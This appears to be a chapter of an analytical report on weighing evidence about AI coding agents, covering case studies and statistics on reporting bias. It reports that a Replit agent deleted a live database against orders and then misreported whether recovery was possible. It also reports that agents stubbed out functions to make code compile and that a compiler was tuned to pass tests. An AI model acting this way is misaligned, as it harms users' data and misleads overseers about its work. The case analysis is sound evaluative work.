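Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how he set 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a compiler for the C language in early 2026. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents ran in a simple loop that started a new session whenever one ended. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000. The compiler built a version of the Linux kernel that boots, and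 it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

Carlini wrote the specification and left most of the design to the agents. He worked mainly on the tests and other feedback that showed them how they were doing. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build. Carlini then had GCC, the standard free C compiler, build most of the files and Claude's compiler build the rest. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had built, so each agent could look for a different bug. This was skilled debugging by a human, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare against, which few programming jobs provide.

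The agents had no internet access, but they could draw on their training. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, argues that the training data clearly included GCC and LLVM, the compiler system he is best known for, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. He doesn't consider this a fault, since he learned from GCC himself. He calls the result a competent textbook implementation that contains nothing novel but is still real progress. His more serious criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests, so the compiler probably won't work well on programs outside them.

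Anthropic published the source code, so outsiders could try it. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the same Linux version without an error, but that linking the files into one program then failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini had already warned that the compiler's own assembler and linker were buggy and that it needed GCC for part of the boot code on ordinary PCs. The failed build suggests that his result was sensitive to the set-up, but it doesn't refute his successful build, since the two may have used different settings.

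In the same trial, SQLite, a widely used database, ran 737 times slower when built with Claude's compiler than when built with GCC with optimisation off. But a single operation out of 42 took about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown is roughly tenfold. The article attributes that operation's slowness to poor use of the processor's fast memory, but the factors it gives would explain at most a 12-fold slowdown, and the operation ran 158,000 times slower. A subtler fault seems more likely, perhaps one that made the database search inefficiently but still return the right answer.

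The compiler shows that agents in early 2026 could produce a large working system of a well-documented kind when given excellent tests. We don't know whether they could have done it without GCC as a reference to check against, or whether they could have maintained the system. Carlini reports that by the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked, which is a discouraging sign for maintenance.

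### The browser

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, announced its browser in January 2026. Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents had run for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. He linked to the repository and showed a screen recording, but never said whether the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive was less careful, writing "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor" and putting its size at three million lines, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*.

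Two days after Lin's post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code didn't compile and that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. Cursor hadn't named a version that worked, so nobody else could reproduce the recording.

Lin's later explanation is compatible with that finding. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said he let the agents commit code with small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have created a bottleneck. Agents usually fixed an error within a few commits, while new ones appeared at a steady rate. A project run this way can make progress even if no single commit is free of errors. At the peak the agents made thousands of commits an hour, so 100 commits could represent a few minutes of work. Still, readers can reasonably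 expect a company that announces a browser to point to one commit that runs.

Willison writes, in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that Cursor added build instructions after the criticism and that he was able to try the browser himself. In Lin's demonstration it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had switched off the unfinished part that handles it. On a forum, embedding-shape confirmed that a later commit compiled, but suspected from the changing author names in the project's log that people had made the final repairs. This is unproven, but if it's right, the agents didn't produce a working browser by themselves.

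"From scratch" was an overstatement as well. The agents had the official web standards and images of correctly drawn pages to check their own against. They also used outside code, including a library that does part of the page layout. Lin said they perhaps should have written that library themselves, but he had never told them how much outside code to use. He also said that the project's purpose was to study how large numbers of agents work together, and that the browser was never meant for real use.

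The critic's next project is better evidence of what agents can do. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that embedding-shapes, infuriated by the hype, used a single agent to build a 20,000-line browser in three days. It displays ordinary pages and uses no outside Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Embedding-shapes had just called Cursor's code "AI slop" and so had little reason to exaggerate what coding agents can do. The result also suggests that Cursor's million lines reflect the number of agents more than the difficulty of the task.

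### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs outside a browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using agents to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He discloses at the top of the post that he works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun the previous December, and that he used a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5.

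Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and usually fixed problems by changing their instructions instead of the code.

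His interventions mattered. Minutes into the main run, agents began running version-control commands that interfered with each other's unsaved work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for everything to compile, agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Without an expert watching, the run might have produced a program that compiled but did very little.

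The check was the strongest of the three. Bun's existing tests are in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same suite on the new version. The suite makes over a million checks on each main platform. All the tests passed on all six platforms before he accepted the port, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed it on his own machine in July. Prisma, a database company, ran a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use exceeded 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the new version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Bun's first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August (Willison, 2026).

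The most pointed criticism came from Zig's creator, who had an interest of his own. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch every fault in a million lines of unreviewed code when it had missed so many in the Zig version. The suite did miss some faults in the port, where Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. But a port only has to behave as the original did, so a suite that missed bugs in the original can still be good at catching those the port introduces. Kelley's stronger point is that the gains in speed and size came partly from work the team could have done in Zig, which makes them poor evidence about AI. He also admits that he hadn't thought the technology was good enough for the port, and this admission deserves considerable weight because it comes from such an unsympathetic source.

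The cost comparison is weaker. Sumner puts the price at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but nobody tried the rewrite that way. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal style of Rust, which Bun doesn't have yet, so the $165,000 doesn't cover all the work. Sumner agrees that more cleanup remains.

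The port also doesn't establish a time horizon of three engineer-years, which would be about 6,000 hours, or 500 times the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6. The work broke down into thousands of small jobs, such as correcting one of some 16,000 compiler errors. A machine could check most of them immediately, so mistakes had little chance to build up as they do in a long task without such checks. The port shows that one expert with a fleet of agents can translate a large, well-tested program to a standard fit for release. We don't know how well a less expert supervisor would have done, or how the same supervisor would have done with a badly tested program.

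All three projects had an exact target: an existing compiler, published standards or the old code. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark has one too, so the projects mostly confirm an ability that benchmarks had already shown. The projects are much weaker evidence on the job version of the question, which has no such target.

### Failures need the same questions

Within hours of the C compiler's release, a user reported that it couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners. According to *CCC vs GCC*, this happened because the compiler didn't look in the right folders for two standard files on a fresh Fedora or Ubuntu system. The failure was real, but a missing folder path is weak evidence about whether agents can write a compiler.

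A more serious failure came in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. After the deletion, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The evidence is good because Lemkin posted the exchanges as they happened and Replit's chief executive accepted that the deletion should never have been possible.

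The set-up matters as much for a failure as it does for a success. The agent had permission to change the live database, and the only safeguard was an instruction in plain language. Few companies would give a new employee that much access, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. The incident shows that an agent could disregard an explicit order and then misreport the consequences. It's good evidence against giving a 2025 agent unsupervised control of a live service, which the job version requires, but it can't show how often such failures happen or whether a 2026 agent would do the same.

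In January 2026, IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* by Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds credit-risk models. Twiss gave several models a short Python program that failed because a column was missing from the data. He asked for finished code without commentary and tried each model ten times. GPT-4's answers were generally useful, for example in helping to expose the missing column. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the column every time, so the program ran without an error but produced meaningless results.

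Twiss's report is better than most practitioner reports because he described the task, repeated it and compared models. Ten out of ten is also enough to show that GPT-5 usually behaved this way on his prompt, because if the true rate were below 74%, ten in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But all ten trials used the same prompt, so they don't show how GPT-5 behaves on others. Twiss also forbade commentary, which ruled out the best answer, telling him that the column didn't exist. An agent that could open the data file might also have behaved differently. The article documents a nasty type of error that a test would miss if it checked only that the code runs, but it doesn't support a title about coding assistants in general.

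### What one case can establish

A single success shows that some AI system can do the task, but a single failure doesn't show that none can, because another model, a better harness or a second attempt might succeed. This favours optimists when the question is whether something is possible, but most forecasting questions are about how often it works.

A single case provides almost no evidence about an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in one trial, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it fails, the interval is 0% to 97.5%. These intervals assume that someone chose the trial before knowing the result, which is rarely true of cases people post online. Impressive cases also become more common as the number of users grows, even if the models stay the same. One success can settle a question about what is "feasible", such as those in the survey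 of AI researchers, but not one about the median programmer.

A failure reported by an expert who tried hard deserves more weight than a complaint from a stranger who tried once, because the stranger may have failed for lack of skill or effort. The compiler needed a small piece of 16-bit code to start Linux on a PC. The code had to fit within 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took over 60. Carlini is an expert, he controlled the harness, he says he tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, and his employer would have preferred a success. Lack of skill or effort is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the limit probably lay in the model.

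### Complaints that exposed real faults

Practitioner reports sometimes reveal problems that benchmarks miss. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic investigated and published its findings later that September. *A postmortem of three recent issues* confirmed three faults in the systems that run its models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of job. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the software that picks each next word leave out the most probable one.

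The first fault shows why a benchmark can miss this kind of problem. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose a misdirected request was half as likely to succeed as a normal one, and normal requests succeeded 75% of the time. The average score would then fall by 0.3 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.9 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. The same assumptions give a drop of 6 points, which a benchmark might have caught if someone had run it during that hour through the same servers.

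Users were more likely to notice the errors because they weren't spread evenly. Once the system had sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to send their later requests there too. Some people therefore ran into errors repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, and both groups described their experience accurately. Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

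Bun's users found a smaller example in 2026, in ordinary software rather than a model. A temporary value left in the code during the port cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272. The whole test suite passed, but real projects then hit the limit.

Complaints are most credible when many unconnected people start reporting the same specific symptom at about the same time, such as stray Thai characters, which users would not imagine. A general feeling that a model has become stupid is much weaker evidence, since people also get used to a model and give it harder work. Either way, a server fault calls for a different response from a model fault. Anthropic could repair its servers in weeks, so a forecaster who moved a date by years because of those complaints would have been wrong.

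### The same person and the same tasks

Strangers' reports differ in the task, the harness, the writer's skill and the standard of success, so a change in their tone may have nothing to do with the models. When one person repeats a task, most of these stay the same, so the results are better evidence of the direction of progress than results from different people would be. Carlini has given the C compiler project to the whole Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6's built Linux.

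They still aren't a clean comparison. Carlini was developing his harness while testing the models, so some of the improvement may come from the harness. The published compiler may also contaminate the training data of later models.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, made a looser comparison. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said coding agents had been of little use for nanochat, a small language-model project with unusual code. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. He still complained that they made wrong assumptions and wrote bloated code. An expert's public change of mind is worth noticing, particularly when he keeps some of his objections. But he was describing his work in general,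 not repeating the same project, so different tasks may explain part of the change.

A personal test set makes this kind of comparison more reliable. The forecaster collects perhaps 30 tasks from their own past work, decides in advance what counts as success, and keeps the tasks private. Each new model gets the same instructions, harness and number of attempts, and the forecaster records every result. Like METR's suite, the set needs a few tasks that no current model can do.

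A small set of tasks supports only modest conclusions. Suppose a new model solves 8 tasks that the old one failed and fails 2 that the old one solved, while the other 20 come out the same. Only the 10 tasks with different results help compare the models. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time, so this result is suggestive at best. A split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would happen about 2% of the time. Even then, the result applies only to the forecaster's own kind of work, and someone who writes websites may get a different answer from someone who writes compilers.

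## Allow for what users choose to post

Few of the reports a forecaster reads come from a set of tasks chosen in advance. Programmers usually decide whether to post after they see how an attempt went, so the share of successes among posts can be very different from the share among attempts. Reading more posts does not reduce this selection effect.

### Posting as a filter

Suppose programmers make 1,000 attempts at some kind of task and 30% succeed. They post 10% of their successes and 2% of their failures. Readers see 30 successes and 14 failures, so 68% of posts report success. If the true success rate then doubles to 60%, readers see 60 successes and 8 failures, and the share rises only to 88%. Someone who relied on the posts would have been far too optimistic at first and then missed much of the improvement.

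To work backwards from posts to attempts, it is easiest to use odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The filter multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two posting rates (the rate for successes divided by the rate for failures), so

true odds = posted odds / ratio of posting rates

In the example, the posted odds are 30/14, or 2.14. Dividing by the ratio of 5 gives true odds of 0.43, or a success rate of 30%. Only the ratio matters, so the answer would be the same if people posted 1% of successes and 0.2% of failures.

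Readers rarely know the ratio. People might be five times as likely to post a success as a failure, or three times as likely to post a failure (a ratio of 1/3). Over that range, a 68% share of successful posts is consistent with any true success rate from 30% to about 87%.

| Ratio of posting rates | True rate if 68% of posts report success | True rate if 88% do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 79% |
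| 1 | 68% | 88% |
| 1/2 | 81% | 94% |
| 1/3 | 87% | 96% |

Collecting 44,000 posts instead of 44 would not narrow this range. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, proved a general version of this point for sites where buyers and sellers rate each other. No amount of feedback can reveal both the true outcomes and the posting rates without some assumption about how people report.

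### The number of attempts

Another problem with striking demonstrations is that their number depends on how many people are trying. If a feat has a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt, the chance that it happens at least once in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995%, with about ten successes expected. Even if only one success in ten is made public, there is a 63% chance that readers see at least one, and people probably post spectacular results more often than that.

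If the number of attempts grows to 100,000, about 100 people will succeed even though the model hasn't changed. A forecaster who counts impressive projects would see a tenfold increase and might mistake it for progress. Similarly, an agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 sessions will do so about ten times in a million, so people can post about such failures regularly even if the failure rate is very low.

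The number of attempts has certainly grown. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which measured the adoption of coding agents in about 130,000 GitHub repositories, cites an earlier dataset showing a sharp increase in pull requests written by agents. One person can also make far more attempts than before. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes three developers who ran about 100 agents at once and received an OpenAI bill of $1,305,088.81 for 30 days. A single result posted by such a team could be the best of thousands of attempts.

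A forecaster can at least estimate the success rate by guessing roughly how many attempts were made. Suppose ten demonstrations of some feat have appeared and people post half of such successes, so there were about 20 successes. The success rate is 0.2% if there were 10,000 attempts and 0.002% if there were a million. Both rates are far too low to support a claim that AI has reached the median programmer's level.

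### What moves the ratio

People like to post what surprises them, so they have less reason to share a working program from a chatbot as such successes become routine. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about projects users had built fell from 4.2% to 1.7% of the total on a large Reddit forum, while complaints of a recent drop in quality rose from 3.9% in November 2023 to 5.0%. Building things with ChatGPT became easier over those years, so the fall in project posts probably reflects fading novelty, although some builders may have moved to forums about coding tools.

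Fading novelty can hide nearly all progress. In the earlier example, suppose the true success rate doubles from 30% to 60%, but people now post only 3% of successes, down from 10%, and still post 2% of failures. The share of posts that report success rises only from 68% to 69%.

Commercial interest pushes the other way, because vendors, consultants and people who sell courses gain from successes and have little reason to publicise failures. That interest isn't always visible at the time. Michels and colleagues single out Peter Steinberger as the most articulate practitioner of intensive work with agents. He wrote his enthusiastic posts in December 2025 and announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. This doesn't make the posts false, but a reader in December couldn't have allowed for an interest that only became public later.

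Even an honest enthusiast will usually show the run that worked. In a Hacker News thread that voxadam started in January 2026, one commenter claimed that a YouTuber who praises coding agents always fails when he tries them on a live stream, then says that it went better earlier. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, because he can choose the best of several runs for a recorded video but not for a live stream. The comment is also a selective report, from an annoyed viewer, so "always" may be an exaggeration.

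Professional anxiety probably lowers the ratio, since programmers who fear for their jobs have a reason to publicise failures. It could also raise the ratio if they worry more about looking out of date. There is little evidence on the size of either effect, and the angriest discussions are a poor source of it. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers about the burden of low-quality AI output, a subject that ensured most posts would be critical. It found sarcasm in 155 of the 978 posts that its coding scheme covered, and a program that sorts posts by their wording could easily count a sarcastic "great job, as always" as praise.

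Maintainers of open-source projects are especially likely to see AI's worst work. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer tool curl, closed its bug-bounty programme after useless AI-written reports took up too much of the maintainers' time. According to Michels and colleagues, he has also praised AI, when used by skilled people, for finding deep vulnerabilities that earlier tools missed. Maintainers can underestimate how often AI helped, because careless AI-written reports are obvious but careful ones may pass as human work.

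The platform then determines which posts people see. In *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026) analysed 14,714 posts from August 2023 to November 2025 on the official forum for Cursor's code editor, and classed 17.8% as positive and 44.7% as negative. But positive posts drew more views and likes on average, so someone who sorts by popularity sees a more favourable mix than someone who reads everything. If each positive post had twice the views of a negative one, positive posts would make up 28% of the posts classed as positive or negative, but 44% of the views of those posts.

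Users who give up on a tool leave the sample. Suppose 40 of a tool's 100 users are satisfied. If half of the other 60 leave, 57% of the remaining users are satisfied, though the tool is no better. Sentiment on the Cursor forum depends heavily on who is still posting. Of posts by people who used Cursor as their main editor, 33% were positive, compared with 2.3% of posts by people whom some obstacle had kept from using it. The share of posts from main users also doubled, from 13.0% in the third quarter of 2023 to 26.6% in the last quarter of 2025. People who expect to like a product are also more likely to get it, and so to review it, which *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), a study of restaurant ratings, calls acquisition bias.

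Employers' secrecy removes reports of both kinds. A bank won't announce that an agent broke its payment system, and a company that has found a profitable way to use agents may not want to tell competitors. The net effect on the ratio is unclear, but secrecy also changes the kind of work people can read about, because hobby projects and new open-source programs are easier to show than old private code. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI helps on new code but that the benefit shrinks or reverses on mature code. If they are right, public reports would be too favourable even if everyone who was free to post did so.

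### How large reporting biases can be

No one knows what share of their experiences programmers post about, but researchers have estimated similar shares in other fields, where they had some record of what people left out.

Dellarocas and Wood studied 51,062 sales of rare coins on eBay in 2002. Buyers commented on 68% of the sales, and 99% of those comments were positive. Their method relied on both buyers and sellers being able to comment, and it assumed that people either told the truth or stayed silent. They used the sales where both commented to measure how often each pair of outcomes occurred among those who commented, and the sales where one or both stayed silent to estimate the rest.

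On these assumptions, about 82% of buyers were satisfied, not 99%. Satisfied buyers posted 82% of the time, very dissatisfied ones 41%, and mildly dissatisfied ones only 1.7%. Satisfied buyers were therefore about 48 times as likely to post as mildly dissatisfied ones, a ratio far outside the range of 5 to 1/3 used above. Fear of retaliation is a likely reason, because a seller could give a bad rating in return. Later data from eBay also suggest that many unhappy people kept quiet. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, 0.39% of 44 million American sales drew negative feedback, while 1% led to a formal dispute. At least 61% of the disputed sales therefore had no negative feedback.

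Hotel guests behaved differently. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, had private satisfaction ratings from a hotel group's guests, including those who never posted a review. Among guests the hotels hadn't asked for a review, the very dissatisfied were the most likely to post and those with moderate experiences the least. Yet the posted reviews still overstated average satisfaction, presumably because far more guests were very satisfied than very dissatisfied. The bias in posted reviews therefore depends on the size of each group as well as how likely its members are to post.

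Medicine has the longest experience with voluntary reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that had looked intensively for harmful drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98% unreported, so the share that was reported varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. Even for specific serious reactions, the median was 85% unreported.

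A posting rate from one setting can be badly wrong in another. Doctors in Canada reported 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, while a single Australian hospital reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Rates also change over time. The German study *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* notes that reporting depends on how new a drug is, media attention and legal requirements, and that nobody can separate these effects in the totals. New AI models also attract attention, so a burst of reports after a release is hard to interpret.

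Sentiment in posts about AI coding tools also varies by venue, so a forecaster could support almost any view of the tools by choosing where to look. On Cursor's forum, 46.4% of posts in the feature request section were positive, against 9.3% in general discussions and none in bug reports. GPT-5 mini classified the posts and agreed with human checkers only 81% of the time, so it may have counted some merely polite feature requests as positive. Elsewhere, *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) found that 59% of the user reviews that discussed the content of AI suggestions were positive.

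Many complaints also have nothing to do with coding ability. Of the 6,570 negative posts on Cursor's forum, 2,576 were about what it could do as a coding tool, and only 319 were about agents that looped, ignored instructions or otherwise failed to finish their work. Many of the others were about login problems, bills, crashes and slow responses. A forecaster should remove these posts before counting failures.

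Overall sentiment about a company can get worse while its models get better. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, examined 668,063 Reddit posts about conversational AI. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, although its models improved greatly. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. Both companies' models were getting better at programming, so the opposite trends must come largely from something else, such as expectations or changes to the product. For example, many users were angry when GPT-5 replaced an OpenAI model they liked.

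Biased reports can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, modelled eBay buyers who are more likely to post when a purchase has taught them something about the seller. Despite this bias, buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 sales. But the researchers had eBay's internal data and a survey to help them estimate how people report, and readers of programming forums usually have neither.

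### When silence is informative

Unlike most programmers, companies that sell coding agents choose what to publish with buyers' reactions in mind. Milgrom (1981) analysed this situation in *Good News and Bad News* and concluded that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose five companies have measured their agents' success rates at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and buyers know that each company has a figure. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each agent's rate is the average, 50%, so the companies at 70% and 90% do better by publishing. The average of the other three is 30%, so the company at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the company at 30% also publishes. Only the company at 10% stays silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is the lowest.

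For the same reason, an omission should count against a report, such as Cursor not saying whether its browser worked. Someone who announces a demonstration knows whether the program ran and roughly how many attempts it took, and could say so in a sentence.

The argument fails if readers can't be sure that the speaker has anything to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives an example in which a seller's test of a product is sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and look like one with no result. Suppose half of all agents are good, and 60% of companies have a conclusive test of their own agent. The 30% of companies with good results publish them. The other 70% stay silent, 30% because their results are bad and 40% because they have no result. Half of that 40%, or 20% of all companies, have good agents, so a silent company has a 29% chance of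 having a good agent. That is lower than the 50% a buyer would assume beforehand, but far from proof that the agent is bad.

Silence is also weaker evidence when people are forbidden to speak or have something to lose by speaking. An employee with a confidentiality agreement may have excellent results and be unable to mention them. A laboratory that stops reporting a benchmark could be hiding a poor score, or it could have found that the tests were broken, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster should check for a public explanation before assuming that the score was poor.

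An individual programmer's silence is very weak evidence of failure, because most people post nothing whether they succeed or fail. With a 30% success rate, and posting rates of 10% after success and 2% after failure, someone who tried the task and posted nothing still had a 28% chance of having succeeded.

### Better ways to collect reports

The best remedy is to choose the reporters before they try the task. A forecaster might recruit 25 programmers, ask each to name their next four suitable tasks in advance, and collect the result of every attempt. If 60 of the 100 attempts succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 50% to 70%, or somewhat wider because the same person's attempts tend to turn out alike. That is still much narrower than the range of 30% to 87% that ordinary posts would leave, however many the forecaster collected.

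A forecaster who knows how many results are missing can still put limits on the success rate. If results arrive for 80 of 100 attempts and 48 are successes, the overall success rate is between 48%, if all the missing attempts failed, and 68%, if they all succeeded. The forecaster can't set such limits from ordinary posts, because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported.

Recruits aren't a perfect sample either, because people who dislike AI may not volunteer and some developers refuse to join trials in which they might have to work without it. Still, recruits include people who would never have started a thread. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment on AI assistants, participants' comments were moderately positive overall, and ten people described limitations.

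People can still give biased reports when asked for them. When Karaman's hotel group asked a random selection of guests for reviews, more guests with moderate experiences responded, but the average rating stayed as inflated as before. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, found that customers of four online retailers who reviewed after an email prompt gave up to half a star more than those who reviewed unprompted. The prompted ratings also stayed stable while the others drifted down. A forecaster who compares last year's forum posts with this year's survey could therefore mistake a change of method for progress. Asking recruits privately whether specific tests passed is safer than asking how they feel about the tool.

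Payment can bring in reports from people who wouldn't otherwise post. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues found that incentives reduced the excess of extreme opinions on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. The payment has to be the same for failures and successes, or it will skew which experiences people report too.

When a report already exists, the forecaster can ask its author about all their attempts, including abandoned ones. A question such as "What were the last ten tasks you gave the agent, and what happened to each?" works better than a request for a typical example, because the author has less freedom to choose. People who report regularly on many tasks also deserve more weight than someone who posts once about a great success or failure. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl,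 2018) examined over 280 million reviews on 25 platforms. Columbia Business School's summary of the work suggests that frequent reviewers represent consumers' preferences better because they are less selective about what they review.

Issue trackers, where projects record bugs and requests, are useful if the forecaster reads a random sample, such as 200 issues from the full list, so that the platform's ranking and catchy titles don't influence the selection. The sample fairly represents the faults people report, but it can't give a success rate, since hardly anyone opens an issue to say that everything worked. A random sample of pull requests by agents is better for estimating the success rate, though it misses attempts that users threw away before submitting anything.

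The easiest remedy is to follow one source over time. If the ratio of posting rates stays constant, it cancels out when the odds at two dates are compared. In the first example, the posted odds rose from 2.14 to 7.5 and the true odds rose from 0.43 to 1.5, both by a factor of 3.5. The forecaster still doesn't know the true odds but does know how much they have improved.

*How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for this kind of tracking. It follows monthly changes in what people discussed in 43,806 issues from the repository of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, between January 2021 and June 2026. Keeping to one repository avoids the jumps that come from switching between forums, but the people who use it and their reasons for posting can still change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts in short windows of equal length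 before and after each model release. This leaves less time for the population of users to change, though a release also brings in curious newcomers.

Measuring the filter directly is better still. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared voluntary reports of reactions to two eye medicines with the reactions that an active study found, both per 10,000 daily doses. A forecaster could compare recruits' results with forum posts in the same way. If recruits succeed in 50% of attempts while 68% of forum posts about similar tasks report success, successes are about 2.1 times as likely to be posted as failures. If 80% of posts report success three months later and that ratio hasn't changed, the estimated true rate is 65%. A forecaster also needs the ratio to turn a post into a likelihood ratio,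 but it won't stay the same for long, so a small group of recruits should repeat the exercise once or twice a year.

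## Interpret what programmers say about their own speed

Recruiting programmers before they start a task removes the posting filter, but it doesn't make them good judges of their own speed. To say how much time AI saved on a task, a programmer has to know how long the task would have taken without AI, and hardly anyone does the same task both ways. The speed uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it, so a task that takes two hours by hand and one hour with AI has an uplift of 2x. A randomised trial can estimate the uplift by randomly assigning which tasks get AI.

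### The 2025 trial

In the trial that found a 19% slowdown, Becker and colleagues paid the 16 developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed real issues from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI permitted and 110 without. The tasks averaged two hours each. Most developers used Cursor's editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

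Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts were further off, although they were offered money for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

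The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they got the effect of AI backwards, and had little chance to notice while working two hours at a time.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The five were that the developers were too optimistic about AI, that they knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, that the AI was unreliable, and that it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed them spending a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing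 prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle.

Over-optimism probably matters most, because developers could choose whether to use the AI. A developer who knew when it would help could have used it only on those tasks and lost no time on the others. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why they felt faster, though the evidence for this was unclear.

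Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down by a similar amount to those who hadn't, and the first 30 to 50 hours of use brought no clear improvement. This weakens the popular objection that the developers didn't know how to use the tools because only 44% had used Cursor before. The size of the slowdown is less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which falls to 19% only after adjusting for the AI tasks having been somewhat harder.

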